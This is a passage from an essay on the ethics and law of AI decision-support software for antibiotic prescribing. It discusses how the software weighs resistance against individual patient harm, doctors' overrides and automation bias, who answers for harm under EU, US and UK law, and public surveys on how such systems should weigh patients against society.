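Waldock and colleagues suggest that a future version could give each recommendation a confidence score. Prescribers could follow recommendations scoring 80 or more without further review, use their discretion between 60 and 79, and refer anything lower to an expert. This might work for finding the right passage in a guideline, but it would be risky in a system that weighs harm to others, because even a high-confidence estimate that a patient has a 12% chance of infection doesn't settle whether she should wait for antibiotics.

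### Thirty doctors in Singapore

*Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* (Huang, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 doctors at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. The interviewers asked about Max, an imaginary surgeon whose hospital has installed an AI system for choosing antibiotics. Tan Tock Seng had used a rule-based prescribing program for years, but 20 of the 30 doctors had no prior knowledge of AI versions.

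In one vignette, a 65-year-old tourist from South India develops a fever two days after bowel surgery. The system has learned from the hospital's past patients, who are mostly local, and she may carry bacteria that are rare in Singapore, so Max has good reason to question its advice. But doctors can supply a missing fact only if they realise it is missing. About a third of the 30 doctors saw the problem without help, 14 saw it only after the interviewer asked where the data came from, and six never addressed it. One doctor would have trusted the software if the hospital's infection specialists had designed it.

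Another vignette comes closer to a dispute about the weighting. The system recommends a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, and Max thinks a broad-spectrum one would cover the infection better but worries about resistance. Fifteen doctors would give the broad-spectrum drug and ten would follow the software. Doctors who didn't choose said they needed to know more about the patient.

The 15 had various reasons, and not all were objections to the weighting. Some doubted the prediction because the system had learned only from local patients. Doctors whose patients have weak immune systems, such as haematologists, tended to think "playing safe" was in the patient's best interest. They may have meant that an ineffective drug is more dangerous for these patients, which is a fact about *B*, or that resistance shouldn't count when someone is so vulnerable. Some may also have been protecting themselves, since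 22 of the 30 thought the doctor would be liable if a patient got worse after the doctor followed the software.

Huang and colleagues also described a patient who refuses the recommended antibiotic because she fears its side effects. About two thirds of the doctors would try to persuade her to take it, and only ten suggested looking for an alternative. Persuasion may well be right if her infection is serious, but she would suffer any side effects, and concern about resistance is no reason to press a drug on someone who doesn't want it. Huang and colleagues worry that AI could make doctors more paternalistic by giving them a supposedly more precise treatment to insist on.

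### Automation bias and suspected sepsis

Override does not protect a patient whose doctor defers to the software out of automation bias. In the Liverpool group's example, a doctor delays treating suspected sepsis on the software's advice, though the doctor's suspicion may well be right. Howard and colleagues point out that experienced clinicians can recognise sepsis from the end of the bed, and that this impression is hard to turn into data. The software therefore lacks some of the best evidence in cases where a delay could kill the patient.

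Marzi, Karacalı Tunç and Marzi (2026), in *Human Factors in AI-Driven Antimicrobial Stewardship*, report that automation bias is more likely when clinicians are busy, short of time or inclined to see software as objective. Their paper is a narrative review, not a new experiment, but the claim is plausible. It also limits how far CAMO-Net's reassuring result applies, because clinicians in that experiment spent about two and a half minutes on each case and no real patients were at risk. A junior doctor in an emergency department at night, with six people waiting, may behave differently.

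Deferring to the system can increase antibiotic use as well as reduce it. Marzi and colleagues mention doctors who continue a broad-spectrum drug on a system's advice after the patient's condition has changed. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings start to ignore important ones. Doctors in the same hospital could dismiss most prompts out of habit and still occasionally defer to one they should have ignored.

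### Showing a probability without a recommendation

Developers could reduce deference by showing the probability of infection without a recommendation. The woman's doctor would see "12%" and decide what to do. A doctor who thought the figure was wrong could dispute it without arguing about values, and no hidden weighting would affect the advice.

Some automation bias would remain, because a low predicted probability of sepsis can still lead a doctor not to treat. Howard and colleagues suggest simulating such scenarios with clinicians before a system goes live.

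Leaving out the recommendation also makes each doctor supply the weighting. Thresholds already varied widely between the Danish clinics, and showing doctors only the probabilities would do little to change that. A patient's treatment would still depend on which doctor she saw, and that doctor might never have thought about the weighting, let alone explained it.

I would show both thresholds instead. For the woman with urinary symptoms, the screen could show her 12% chance of infection next to the 15% threshold, and add that the threshold would be 5% if only her own interests counted. Her doctor would then see that the advice to wait depends on counting harm to others. These two lines would have to be on the main screen because clinicians seldom open explanations.

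The display would still include a recommendation, so some doctors would still defer to it. For suspected sepsis, a blunter safeguard makes sense: once a doctor has recorded the suspicion, the software would never advise against an antibiotic. Some patients would get an antibiotic they didn't need, but a patient who does have sepsis could die without one.

### How one-sided override changes the weighting

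Doctors may override advice to withhold antibiotics much more often than advice to prescribe them. In a hypothetical example, a system recommends antibiotics for 800 of 1,000 patients and advises against them for the other 200. Doctors follow every recommendation to prescribe but also treat 80 of those 200, so the number of courses avoided falls from 200 to 120.

Overrides can change the effective weighting more than they appear to. Suppose the system uses the 15% threshold for mild illness, which corresponds to a weighting of 1, and the 200 patients' chances of infection range evenly from 0 to 15%. If doctors treat the 80 with the highest chances, everyone above 9% gets an antibiotic. A 9% threshold corresponds to a weighting of 0.4 in the threshold formula, so harm to others counts less than half as much as the people who set the weighting intended. This happens without anyone deciding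 to change the weighting, which is still set to 1 in the software.

This calculation assumes that the doctors had no new information about the 80 patients. If they had some, they may have corrected the predictions without changing the weighting. But new information should sometimes count against treatment too. Among the 800 patients the system recommends treating, a few will have started using a new soap that explains the burning, and others will already be getting better. Doctors who act only on the facts that favour an antibiotic give resistance less weight, even if every fact is true. If they also withheld the drug from 40 of the 800, the number of courses avoided would rise from 120 to 160.

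Overrides are likely to favour broader drugs. Talianu and colleagues note that concern for the individual patient often leads doctors to choose broad-spectrum drugs before test results arrive. The British and Singaporean doctors leaned the same way, but they were responding to written cases, which can't show how often this happens on a ward. An INSPIRE prompt appears only after a doctor has ordered an extended-spectrum drug, so overriding it can only favour the broader drug.

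Doctors sometimes prefer a more restrained choice of antibiotic than the software recommends. *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* reports interviews about a pilot system in Germany. Doctors' acceptance of the system's advice depended largely on how plausible it seemed. One doctor called its suggestion of piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum drug, "very far-fetched" as a first treatment for patients arriving at the hospital.

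A developer who expected one-sided override could compensate by raising the weighting on resistance. If doctors ignored 40% of the advice to withhold, the system would have to give that advice for about 333 patients to avoid 200 courses. This would avoid the intended number of courses, but patients whose doctors follow the software would bear more risk than the people who set the original weighting had approved. Banning override would be worse, because doctors could no longer act on what they know about the patient.

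### What recorded reasons could reveal

Waldock and colleagues want regulators to require logs that include doctors' reasons for overriding the system. For antibiotics, it might be enough for the doctor to click one of three options: "I know something the system doesn't", "I think the predicted risk is wrong" or "I accept the risk estimate but would treat anyway".

If many doctors report the same missing fact, developers can add it to the system. The hospital can check doctors' doubts about predictions against laboratory results, provided it sends a sample from every patient. In the invented example, the 80 patients whom doctors chose to treat had an average predicted risk of 12%, so about ten would have an infection if the predictions were accurate. If 24 do, the doctors probably noticed something the system missed, but if ten do, their doubts didn't identify patients at higher risk.

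Doctors who choose the last option are objecting to the weighting, or at least to how it applies to their patient. If most of them are haematologists, the software may be setting *B* too low for patients with weak immune systems. If they come from every specialty and the predictions are accurate, clinicians probably don't accept the weighting. Whoever sets the weighting should know that, but the objections wouldn't prove it wrong, because the people who might catch resistant bacteria can't record their views on the form.

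The reasons doctors record for overriding the system won't always be the real ones. A busy doctor may click whichever option comes first. One who feared a complaint may claim to have had information the system didn't have, because that looks better in the patient's record.

A log of overrides also misses every case in which a doctor followed bad advice, so the hospital should ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted recommendations too. It also leaves out doctors who no longer open the software. Leibovici and colleagues found that doctors had almost stopped consulting TREAT in its last months of routine use, so a log from that period might have contained hardly any overrides.

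## Who answers for a harmful recommendation

Suppose the woman with mild urinary symptoms follows the software's advice and goes home without an antibiotic. On the second evening she starts to shiver. The clinic hasn't phoned, so she assumes it will pass and goes to bed. By morning she is confused and her blood pressure is falling. A hospital treats her for sepsis that began in an infected kidney, and she survives with permanent kidney damage. The laboratory result arrives while she is in intensive care and shows *E. coli* that a standard antibiotic would probably have killed on the first day.

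### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

On the invented figures, her chance of infection was 12%. If the system had counted only her interests, the threshold would have been 5% and she would have received the drug. The weighting was therefore a cause of her sepsis, along with the doctor's decision and her delay in seeking help.

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. If the 12% was accurate, 12 of every 100 women who get this advice have an infection, and occasionally one will become dangerously ill. The people who chose the threshold should have known this. They may have been right to accept that risk, in which case nobody is to blame for her sepsis.

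Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and it can exist without blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product no matter how careful it was. A careless doctor can also be to blame without being liable, for example if the patient recovers anyway.

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences or demand a change. This is close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses for public bodies. People can be accountable for a decision even if it has harmed no one. Whoever set the weighting at 1 should be able to defend that number before the woman falls ill, and should still have to defend it afterwards, even if it was a good choice.

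In their draft on moral AI, Bolton and colleagues ask who is accountable when advice on antibiotics harms the patient or the public. Clinicians must already give reasons for disputed decisions, and the draft suggests that developers will probably need to do the same. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* (Giacobbe, Vena and Bassetti, 2025) also calls for better legal and ethical frameworks. Neither paper specifies who should answer for which part of a recommendation.

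### Four ways the advice could have been wrong

The woman's sepsis could have come from any of four faults, which would look much the same to her.

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | The software says 12%, but 30% of women like her have an infection | Laboratory results from many patients with the same prediction | The developer, and the clinic if it never checked the predictions on its own patients |
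| Indefensible weighting | Her chance is 40%, but the system advises waiting because it counts harm to others five times as heavily as harm to her | The weighting and the reasons for it | Whoever chose the weighting, and whoever approved it for the clinic |
| Wrong kind of patient | The developer built the system for hospital wards, where nurses would notice a fever within hours | The system's stated purpose, compared with how the clinic uses it | The clinic, or the developer if it sold the system for use in clinics |
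| Careless clinician | The doctor doesn't ask about back pain, or forgets to tell her to come back if she has a fever | The record of the consultation and her own account | The doctor and the doctor's employer |

Her infection alone is almost no evidence of whether the 12% was right, but laboratory results from other women could settle that. It is harder to show that the weighting was bad. In the table's example, the developer could have reached the 55% threshold with a weighting of 5, or with a weighting of 1 and an estimate of *E*, the harm to other people, five times as high. The developer would have to defend a high estimate with scientific evidence. Such evidence can't justify a high weighting, so someone would have to explain why a stranger's illness should count for more than hers.

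The faults can also combine. If the prediction is slightly low, the weighting slightly high and the doctor slightly hurried, each person involved could fairly say the others' mistakes mattered more. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it arose in large bureaucracies long before machine learning.

### The responsibility gap

Software that learns raises a further doubt, which is whether anyone can fairly answer for some of the harm it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this problem its name. The argument runs as follows:

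1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change during use. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and the operator can't control it.
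4. For some of what such machines do, therefore, nobody can fairly take responsibility.
5. Society can't realistically give them up, because simpler machines can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with the gap.

The claim that nobody wrote the rules fits the prediction much better than the weighting. A neural network may have learned from thousands of records that women like her have a 12% chance of infection, and perhaps nobody can say exactly how. But in a system built on the threshold formula, a person chose the weighting. Matthias similarly distinguishes programs whose rules people can read and correct from neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from behaviour. The claim that nobody wrote the rules is stronger for a general-purpose language model, which has no weighting for anyone to read, but somebody still decided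 to let it advise on antibiotics without measuring its threshold.

One of Matthias's examples involves a choice much like a weighting. A program looked for lung cancer in biopsy images, and its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias argues that the programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error, so can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if users knew the program's limits. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for one false alarm, but the programmer still decided how many healthy people it was acceptable to frighten to catch one more cancer, and could explain that decision to them. With antibiotics, it is also much less obvious which error is more dangerous, because the two errors harm different people.

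Requiring knowledge and control also seems too strict. The developer could have predicted that a few of the women advised to wait would get sepsis, even though it couldn't have predicted that this woman would be one of them. Matthias objects in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against error, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But people often answer for risks they know only as rates. A vaccine company has to justify how often its product causes a serious reaction, even if it can't say who will have one.

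According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller don't find it troubling that nobody may be to blame for some failures, such as when a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller consider such failures acceptable if the technology reduces risk overall and keeps each person's risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what reasonable care means for AI, which is the hard question. Antibiotic software adds another difficulty because it involves two conflicting risks. A clinic would treat everyone to minimize the risk from untreated infection but almost no one to minimize the risk from resistance, so someone still has to choose between these risks and defend the choice.

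Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate focuses too much on blame. They describe how public agencies that automate decisions move discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies whose work few outsiders can examine. Building the weighting into software similarly moves discretion away from the doctor. The woman can ask her doctor why she didn't get an antibiotic, but she can't question the person who set the weighting.

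They also worry about engineers who don't realise they have any moral responsibility. A developer who picks the threshold that gives the most correct predictions may sincerely believe the choice is only technical, because nobody told them that it also sets how much other people's infections count. Holding such a developer accountable after a patient gets sepsis would be less useful than requiring a justification for the threshold before the clinic installs the system.

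### Clinicians as liability sinks

An injured patient usually looks for someone to sue, and the doctor is closest. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the doctor to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip, because the doctor may absorb the legal consequences of a recommendation that other people designed. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares an interest in the paper as someone who could bear this liability.

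Their argument is about the United Kingdom. Under guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The doctor can accept the software's recommendation or replace it, but usually has no say in how the developer built it and may not know where it is weak. If the patient sues, a claim against the doctor needs less evidence than one against the developer, and the doctor's employer has the money to pay. The doctor can try to recover part of the cost from the developer, but the contract may exclude this.

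An employer or insurer often pays the compensation, so doctors don't usually lose their savings. But the employer pays for a doctor's negligence only if a court finds, or the parties accept, that the doctor was negligent. Lawton and colleagues also point to the harm that clinicians suffer after an error, which can include depression and post-traumatic stress. Doctors can usually learn from their own mistakes, but when software they can't understand makes a mistake, they may learn only to stop using it.

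Developers' contracts can make this worse. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article on a site for doctors, argues that terms of service often amount to a list of checks the clinician must carry out. For example, a warning that output may contain errors makes it the clinician's job to find them. Doctors can check a drug dose against a reference book, but a contract could also make them answer for a weighting they can't check because the company doesn't disclose it.

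Lawton and colleagues suggest that software could show what is likely to happen under each treatment and leave the doctor and patient to decide. They admit that the doctor might still be liable, but they think doctors would accept liability more readily for a decision they understood and controlled. For antibiotics, the doctor would then supply the weighting and could fairly answer for it. This would be fairer to the doctor, but the weighting would usually go unrecorded, so it would be harder for anyone else to examine how much harm to others had counted.

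### A weighting that outsiders can inspect

Software could also make accountability easier. Ribers and Ullrich could only estimate the thresholds behind Danish doctors' prescriptions. No patient could have looked up her doctor's threshold, and most of the doctors probably couldn't have stated it. A developer who writes the weighting into a system can publish it, and critics can then calculate the effect of changing it.

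A published weighting of 1 can't be interpreted without the units and the estimate of harm it multiplies. For the woman's clinic, the developer would need to publish both *E* and the weighting, along with the thresholds they produce in mild and severe illness, and give reasons for each. The INSPIRE papers fall short of this because they give the 10% cutoff but not the panel's reasoning.

Investigators also need to know which version of the system advised her. Howard and colleagues recommend retraining prediction models periodically, perhaps every month, and controlling the versions in use. Suppose the clinic's software gave her 12% in March, and a new version gives the same woman 18% in April. An investigator who ran the new version would see it recommend an antibiotic and might blame the doctor for ignoring that advice. The clinic should keep a record of the model version, the weighting,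 the information entered about her and the exact advice shown on the screen.

Someone outside the company then has to audit the system and have the power to demand changes. The auditor could compare the system's predictions with laboratory results, and work out the effective weighting from what doctors did after seeing the advice. The auditor should also test the system on invented patients to find the threshold at which its advice switches, as researchers could with a language model. If the advice switches at 25% for mild illness when the published threshold is 15%, the system isn't using the published weighting.

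An audit like that matters because a system may also account for resistance outside the value labelled "weighting", as Lee and Liu's simulated ward showed. Companies may also refuse to disclose details they regard as trade secrets. Giacobbe and colleagues recommend an interpretable model whenever it performs about as well as an opaque one, which would at least make the prediction easier to examine.

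Publishing the weighting can also fail to make anyone accountable for it if nobody has to respond to objections. A patient group might show that a clinic's weighting is far higher than its stated reasons support, and the company could leave it unchanged.

### The patient who can sue and the stranger who can't

The woman knows she became ill, when she asked for help and who sent her home. Her medical records and the laboratory result connect her injury to the decision not to treat. Someone who later dies of a resistant infection usually does not know whose antibiotics helped the strain to spread. Genetic sequencing might show that two patients carried the same strain, but not which of thousands of courses of antibiotics made it common. Even if sequencing could identify the course, the prescriber owed a duty of care mainly to the patient in the consulting room.

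Delayed treatment and antibiotic resistance can still harm similar numbers of people. Suppose 10,000 women, each with a 12% chance of infection, wait for test results before treatment. About 1,200 have an infection and are treated later, so the policy avoids about 8,800 antibiotic courses. If the delay leads to sepsis in one of every 1,000 infected women, about one woman develops sepsis, like the patient in this case. By the crude average of one death from resistance for every 7,000 prescriptions, the policy also prevents about one death. The woman with sepsis can sue, but nobody can identify the person who survived because of the policy.

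Howard and colleagues warn developers not to let a system's scoring give too much weight to harms from undertreatment that are unlikely but easy to identify, such as a death from sepsis. Lawsuits and complaints lead the people who use the system to give these harms too much weight as well.

The threshold formula shows how large this effect could be. With the earlier figures for mild illness, an antibiotic benefits the patient on average if the chance of infection is above 5%. Suppose a doctor ignores harm to others, but dreads a complaint about a missed infection as much as the patient dreads the infection. The doctor then counts the benefit of treating as 20 instead of 10, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 2.5%. Patients with a 2.5% to 5% chance of infection would get an antibiotic that does them more harm than good on average.

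If patients could claim just as easily for side effects, the doctor's cost of prescribing would double as well, and the threshold would return to 5%, the same as for a weighting of zero. Claims by patients can at best make doctors take full account of patients' interests, and they give no one a reason to consider the stranger's.

This is a good reason to expect liability to push towards treatment, but there is little evidence that it does so with antibiotics. Hospital doctors in Wojcik and colleagues' review feared lawsuits, and most of those interviewed in Singapore expected liability to fall on the doctor, but these beliefs don't show how much less doctors would prescribe if nobody could sue them. Measuring that would require comparing similar doctors under different liability rules.

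The Danish clinics are weak evidence that liability rules might matter. Danish patients usually claim from a compensation scheme instead of suing their doctor, and the clinics' average threshold was fairly high, at 56%. But Danish medicine also has a long tradition of restraint with antibiotics, which could explain the high threshold just as well.

Liability doesn't always favour treatment. A patient can sue over a severe reaction to a drug she never needed. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic in line with an accepted guideline has a strong defence, so a well-supported public policy of waiting could make doctors less afraid to wait. Software from a private company probably gives less protection unless the profession has accepted its advice. Doctors usually feel safer overriding its advice to wait, because a patient who gets an unnecessary antibiotic seldom finds out.

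### The European Union

Two bodies of EU law matter here, one on compensation and one on how companies build AI and clinics use it. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In the first days of December 2026, the 1985 directive therefore still governed the woman's case. Her clinic's existing software would normally stay under the old rules, though a later substantial modification could bring it under the new ones.

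Under the new directive, a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

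A wrong probability fits these rules fairly well, because the patient could argue that software that gives a probability of 12% when the true figure is 30% isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Whether a deliberate weighting could be a defect is less clear. The software would have worked as its makers intended, and a court would have to decide how much risk patients should expect to bear for other people. The directive wouldn't help a stranger with a resistant infection, who still couldn't show which recommendation contributed to it. The doctor's own negligence remains a matter for national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

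The AI Act imposes duties on the people who make and use high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's summary, explains that most decision-support software is high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers will have to design these systems so that a person can oversee them, avoid relying on them too much and disregard their output. Clinics will have to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The systems must also keep logs, which an investigator could use to check what the software recommended to the woman's doctor.

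None of these high-risk duties applied to her clinic in December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A system already on the market by then must meet them only if its makers later change its design significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Moving the weighting from 1 to 2 would raise her threshold from 15% to 25%, but it is unclear whether a new weighting would count as a significant change.

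One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where device law already gives equivalent protection.

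The duties may change again before they take effect. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on this reform of device law in early December 2026. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but its vote doesn't change the law.

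Human oversight would also help less with a bad weighting than with a bad prediction. A trained doctor may notice that a prediction of 12% seems too low for this patient, but can't check the weighting unless the developer discloses it. The Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right applies to a separate list of uses that leaves out most medical devices.

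### The United States

Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on this exemption in January 2026. *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm*, a guide by the technology company SoftwareSeni, says the FDA may choose not to pursue the makers of certain tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as higher risk and is more likely to regard an opaque algorithm as a device.

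The woman's system is more likely to escape device regulation than one that advises on suspected sepsis, because it advises on a mild illness. But to review the basis for "no antibiotic today", her doctor would need to know that the threshold is 15% and that it would be 5% if the system did not count harm to others. A company that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to disclose its weighting. The FDA might interpret the exemption's condition less strictly, though, and a doctor could argue that the 12% estimate and its sources were enough.

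Freedom from FDA review doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. Under state malpractice law, the woman would have to show that her doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused her sepsis. Following the software's recommendation isn't a defence by itself. An adviser quoted in *The Hospitalist*, a trade publication, says clinicians remain liable for a bad decision even if AI drives it. *Medical Economics* (2025) reported on a *JAMA Health Forum* brief arguing that AI assistance could increase both doctors' liability and the strain on them unless health systems and lawmakers act.

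If the doctor acted reasonably but the prediction was wrong, the patient would do better to sue the developer. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law, so her chances would depend partly on which state's law applies. A chapter in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes the law as complex and still evolving, with clinicians, institutions and developers all potentially liable. Suing the developer over the weighting would be even more unusual, because a jury would have to decide whether a company may accept risk to a customer's patient to protect the public.

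### The United Kingdom

In England, the woman would most likely bring a negligence claim against her doctor or the clinic. She would have to show that no responsible body of doctors would have waited, or that their reasons for waiting were illogical. Many doctors would have waited too, given her mild symptoms, lack of fever and 12% chance of infection, so this claim would probably fail. It would be stronger if the doctor missed her back pain or never told her to return if she developed a fever. Failing to tell her about the risk of waiting could support a separate claim. Since 2019, a state scheme has covered negligence claims against NHS general practices in England, so her doctor probably wouldn't pay personally.

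She would have more trouble holding the developer liable. Lawton and colleagues explain that software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Whether a product is defective under the Act depends on its condition when the company supplied it, which makes later updates hard to challenge. The Act also lets producers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. She could try to prove the developer was negligent, but she would need costly expert evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025.

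She might therefore get nothing from anyone. If the prediction was wrong but her doctor reasonably trusted it, her negligence claim fails, and she may have no claim against the developer. If the prediction and the weighting were both sound and her doctor was careful, no one was at fault. The lack of compensation is hardest to defend in this second case, because she would have had the antibiotic if the system had not counted the harm to other people.

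Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm involving AI. A scheme that paid without proof of fault would suit antibiotic software particularly well. The UK already makes a fixed payment to people severely disabled by certain vaccines, without requiring proof of negligence. Like vaccination, waiting for a laboratory result protects other people as well as the patient. Paying the few patients whom waiting seriously injures would also turn part of that harm into a budget expense that the people who set the weighting would have to notice.

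## What the public prefers when asked

Compensation would help patients harmed by waiting, but it wouldn't show whether they would have agreed to take that risk for other people. Researchers have asked the public versions of this question. In the largest survey, most people preferred an AI that ignores resistance to one that limits antibiotics because of it. Other studies, which offered milder options or gave people more information, found more support for restraint.

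### Two imaginary AI doctors

*Barriers to the widespread adoption of diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Ito, Wada and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers from 41,978 people in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Taiwan, Australia, Brazil and Russia. Online survey companies collected the answers between January 2020 and June 2021, with equal quotas of men and women in each age group from the twenties to the sixties.

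The survey described two hypothetical systems that diagnose patients and choose drugs by themselves. The "World" AI aims to reduce total deaths from resistance. It gives no antibiotic for rare infections or for infections that rest would cure, even if the patient is suffering. The "Individual" AI ignores resistance and prescribes antibiotics even as a precaution against infections the patient is unlikely to get.

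If only one of them could exist, a minority in every country would choose the World AI, from 21.8% in Russia to 43.9% in Brazil. Women and older people chose it less often than men and younger people did.

Many respondents didn't want everyone to use the same system. Support for a single standard AI ranged from 33.3% in Japan to 54.0% in the United States. When the survey asked how common each AI should be, between 68.6% and 91.2% wanted some of both. Outside Japan, the most common answer was half and half, while about a quarter of Japanese respondents wanted no World AI. Ito and colleagues argue that having both can't solve the problem, because patients would gradually move to the Individual AI. They suggest charging more to consult that AI.

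The half-and-half answers don't show which weighting respondents prefer. Some may have wanted patients to choose for themselves, and others a compromise between the two systems. A system with a moderate weighting would give the same advice to everyone with the same illness and risks, but in a half-and-half society the advice would depend on which AI the patient happened to see.

### Restraint for strangers, antibiotics for oneself

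In the same survey, people chose which AI they would want for themselves, their family, their children, their partner, a friend and a stranger. In *Social dilemma in the excess use of antimicrobials incurring antimicrobial resistance*, Ito, Wada and colleagues (2022) sorted respondents by their answers for themselves and for a stranger.

| AI for oneself | AI for a stranger | Share of respondents, lowest to highest country |
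|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 47.4% (United Kingdom) to 67.0% (Russia) |
| World | World | 14.0% (Russia) to 28.9% (Brazil) |
| Individual | World | 14.5% (Brazil) to 27.5% (Japan) |
| World | Individual | 3.0% to 5.3% |

Ito and colleagues call the people in the third row free-riders, meaning they benefit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves. When others take fewer antibiotics, the drugs keep working even for people who still take them freely. One free-rider adds very little resistance, but the drugs stop working if everyone behaves that way.

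This reading of the answers is reasonable, but others are possible. In five countries, people chose the Individual AI for their children more often than for themselves, which looks more like protectiveness than selfishness. Someone might also pick the World AI for a stranger without thinking about resistance, because a stranger's discomfort bothers them less. Some answers were probably careless. If most people in the bottom row clicked the wrong box, a similar number of apparent free-riders may have too.

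A free-rider also has to gain something, and *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* includes this in its condition for overuse. An antibiotic's side effects usually outweigh its benefit to a patient who doesn't have the infection it treats and is unlikely to get it. Many people who chose the Individual AI for themselves may have thought it would be better for them, when it would often have left them worse off.

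In the 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues compare antibiotic use to a prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate is always the best strategy for each person, because most people chose the Individual AI even when everyone had to have the same one. But this result is evidence against the comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person would most like to take antibiotics freely while others hold back, but would still prefer everyone holding back to nobody doing so. If everyone must have the same AI, nobody can free-ride, so someone with those preferences should choose the World AI.

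Brazil's totals fit this prediction, since 43.4% wanted the World AI for strangers and 43.9% chose it as the only system. Russia's don't, since at least 27% wanted it for strangers but only 21.8% chose it as the only system. The largest group in every country wanted the Individual AI for both themselves and strangers, so they weren't asking others to make a sacrifice they refused to make. They seem to have preferred no restraint to restraint as severe as the World AI's.

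### A choice between extremes

Neither AI resembles a system that anyone has seriously proposed. With the invented figures for mild illness, a weighting of zero gives a threshold of 5%, and the Individual AI would prescribe even below that. The World AI would refuse an antibiotic to someone who definitely has an infection if rest would cure it. With the same figures, that requires a weighting of at least 9.5, which counts harm to a stranger more than nine times as much as harm to the patient. Someone who finds this outrageous might still accept a weighting of 0.5 or 1, but the survey offered no such option.

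Respondents may also have understood the sacrifice better than the reason for it. Ito and colleagues wanted intuitive answers, so the questionnaire didn't say explicitly that the World AI was meant to reduce total deaths. They didn't test what respondents knew about resistance or whether respondents understood the questions, and they acknowledge that better-informed people might choose differently. The survey companies removed people who gave inconsistent personal details or finished in under a minute, which is a weak check for a question this hard. Yet the 2025 paper uses the term "deliberate ignorers" for respondents who wanted the Individual AI to be the single standard.

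Respondents had signed up to online panels and chosen to take part, so they may differ from the rest of the public. The age quotas also left out everyone over 69, although deaths from resistance have risen most among people aged 70 and over. Japanese opinion barely changed between January and July 2020, despite the start of the pandemic, which suggests the answers weren't random. But all the surveys came before ChatGPT, and Ito and colleagues think attitudes to AI may have changed since.

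### One's own doctor and other people's doctors

In *Impartiality and infectious disease*, Dao, Douglas and colleagues (2019) asked about doctors instead of AI. They recruited 158 people, almost all Americans, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Rather than choosing between two extremes, participants rated whom a doctor should put first when a patient's health conflicts with society's, on a scale from 1 ("always the individual") to 7 ("always society as a whole").

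For medical decisions in general, 50.3% of participants favoured the individual and 32.0% favoured society. Participants also read a short explanation of how antibiotic use leads to resistance and what this costs society. For antibiotics for a mild infection that would clear up by itself, 39.2% favoured the individual and 45.5% favoured society.

People were less willing to put society first when they were the patient. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for antibiotics was 4.04 for doctors in general and 3.79 for the participant's own doctor. For medical decisions in general, the averages were 3.65 and 3.30. Ito and colleagues found the same tendency with strangers, but here the difference is only about a quarter to a third of a point.

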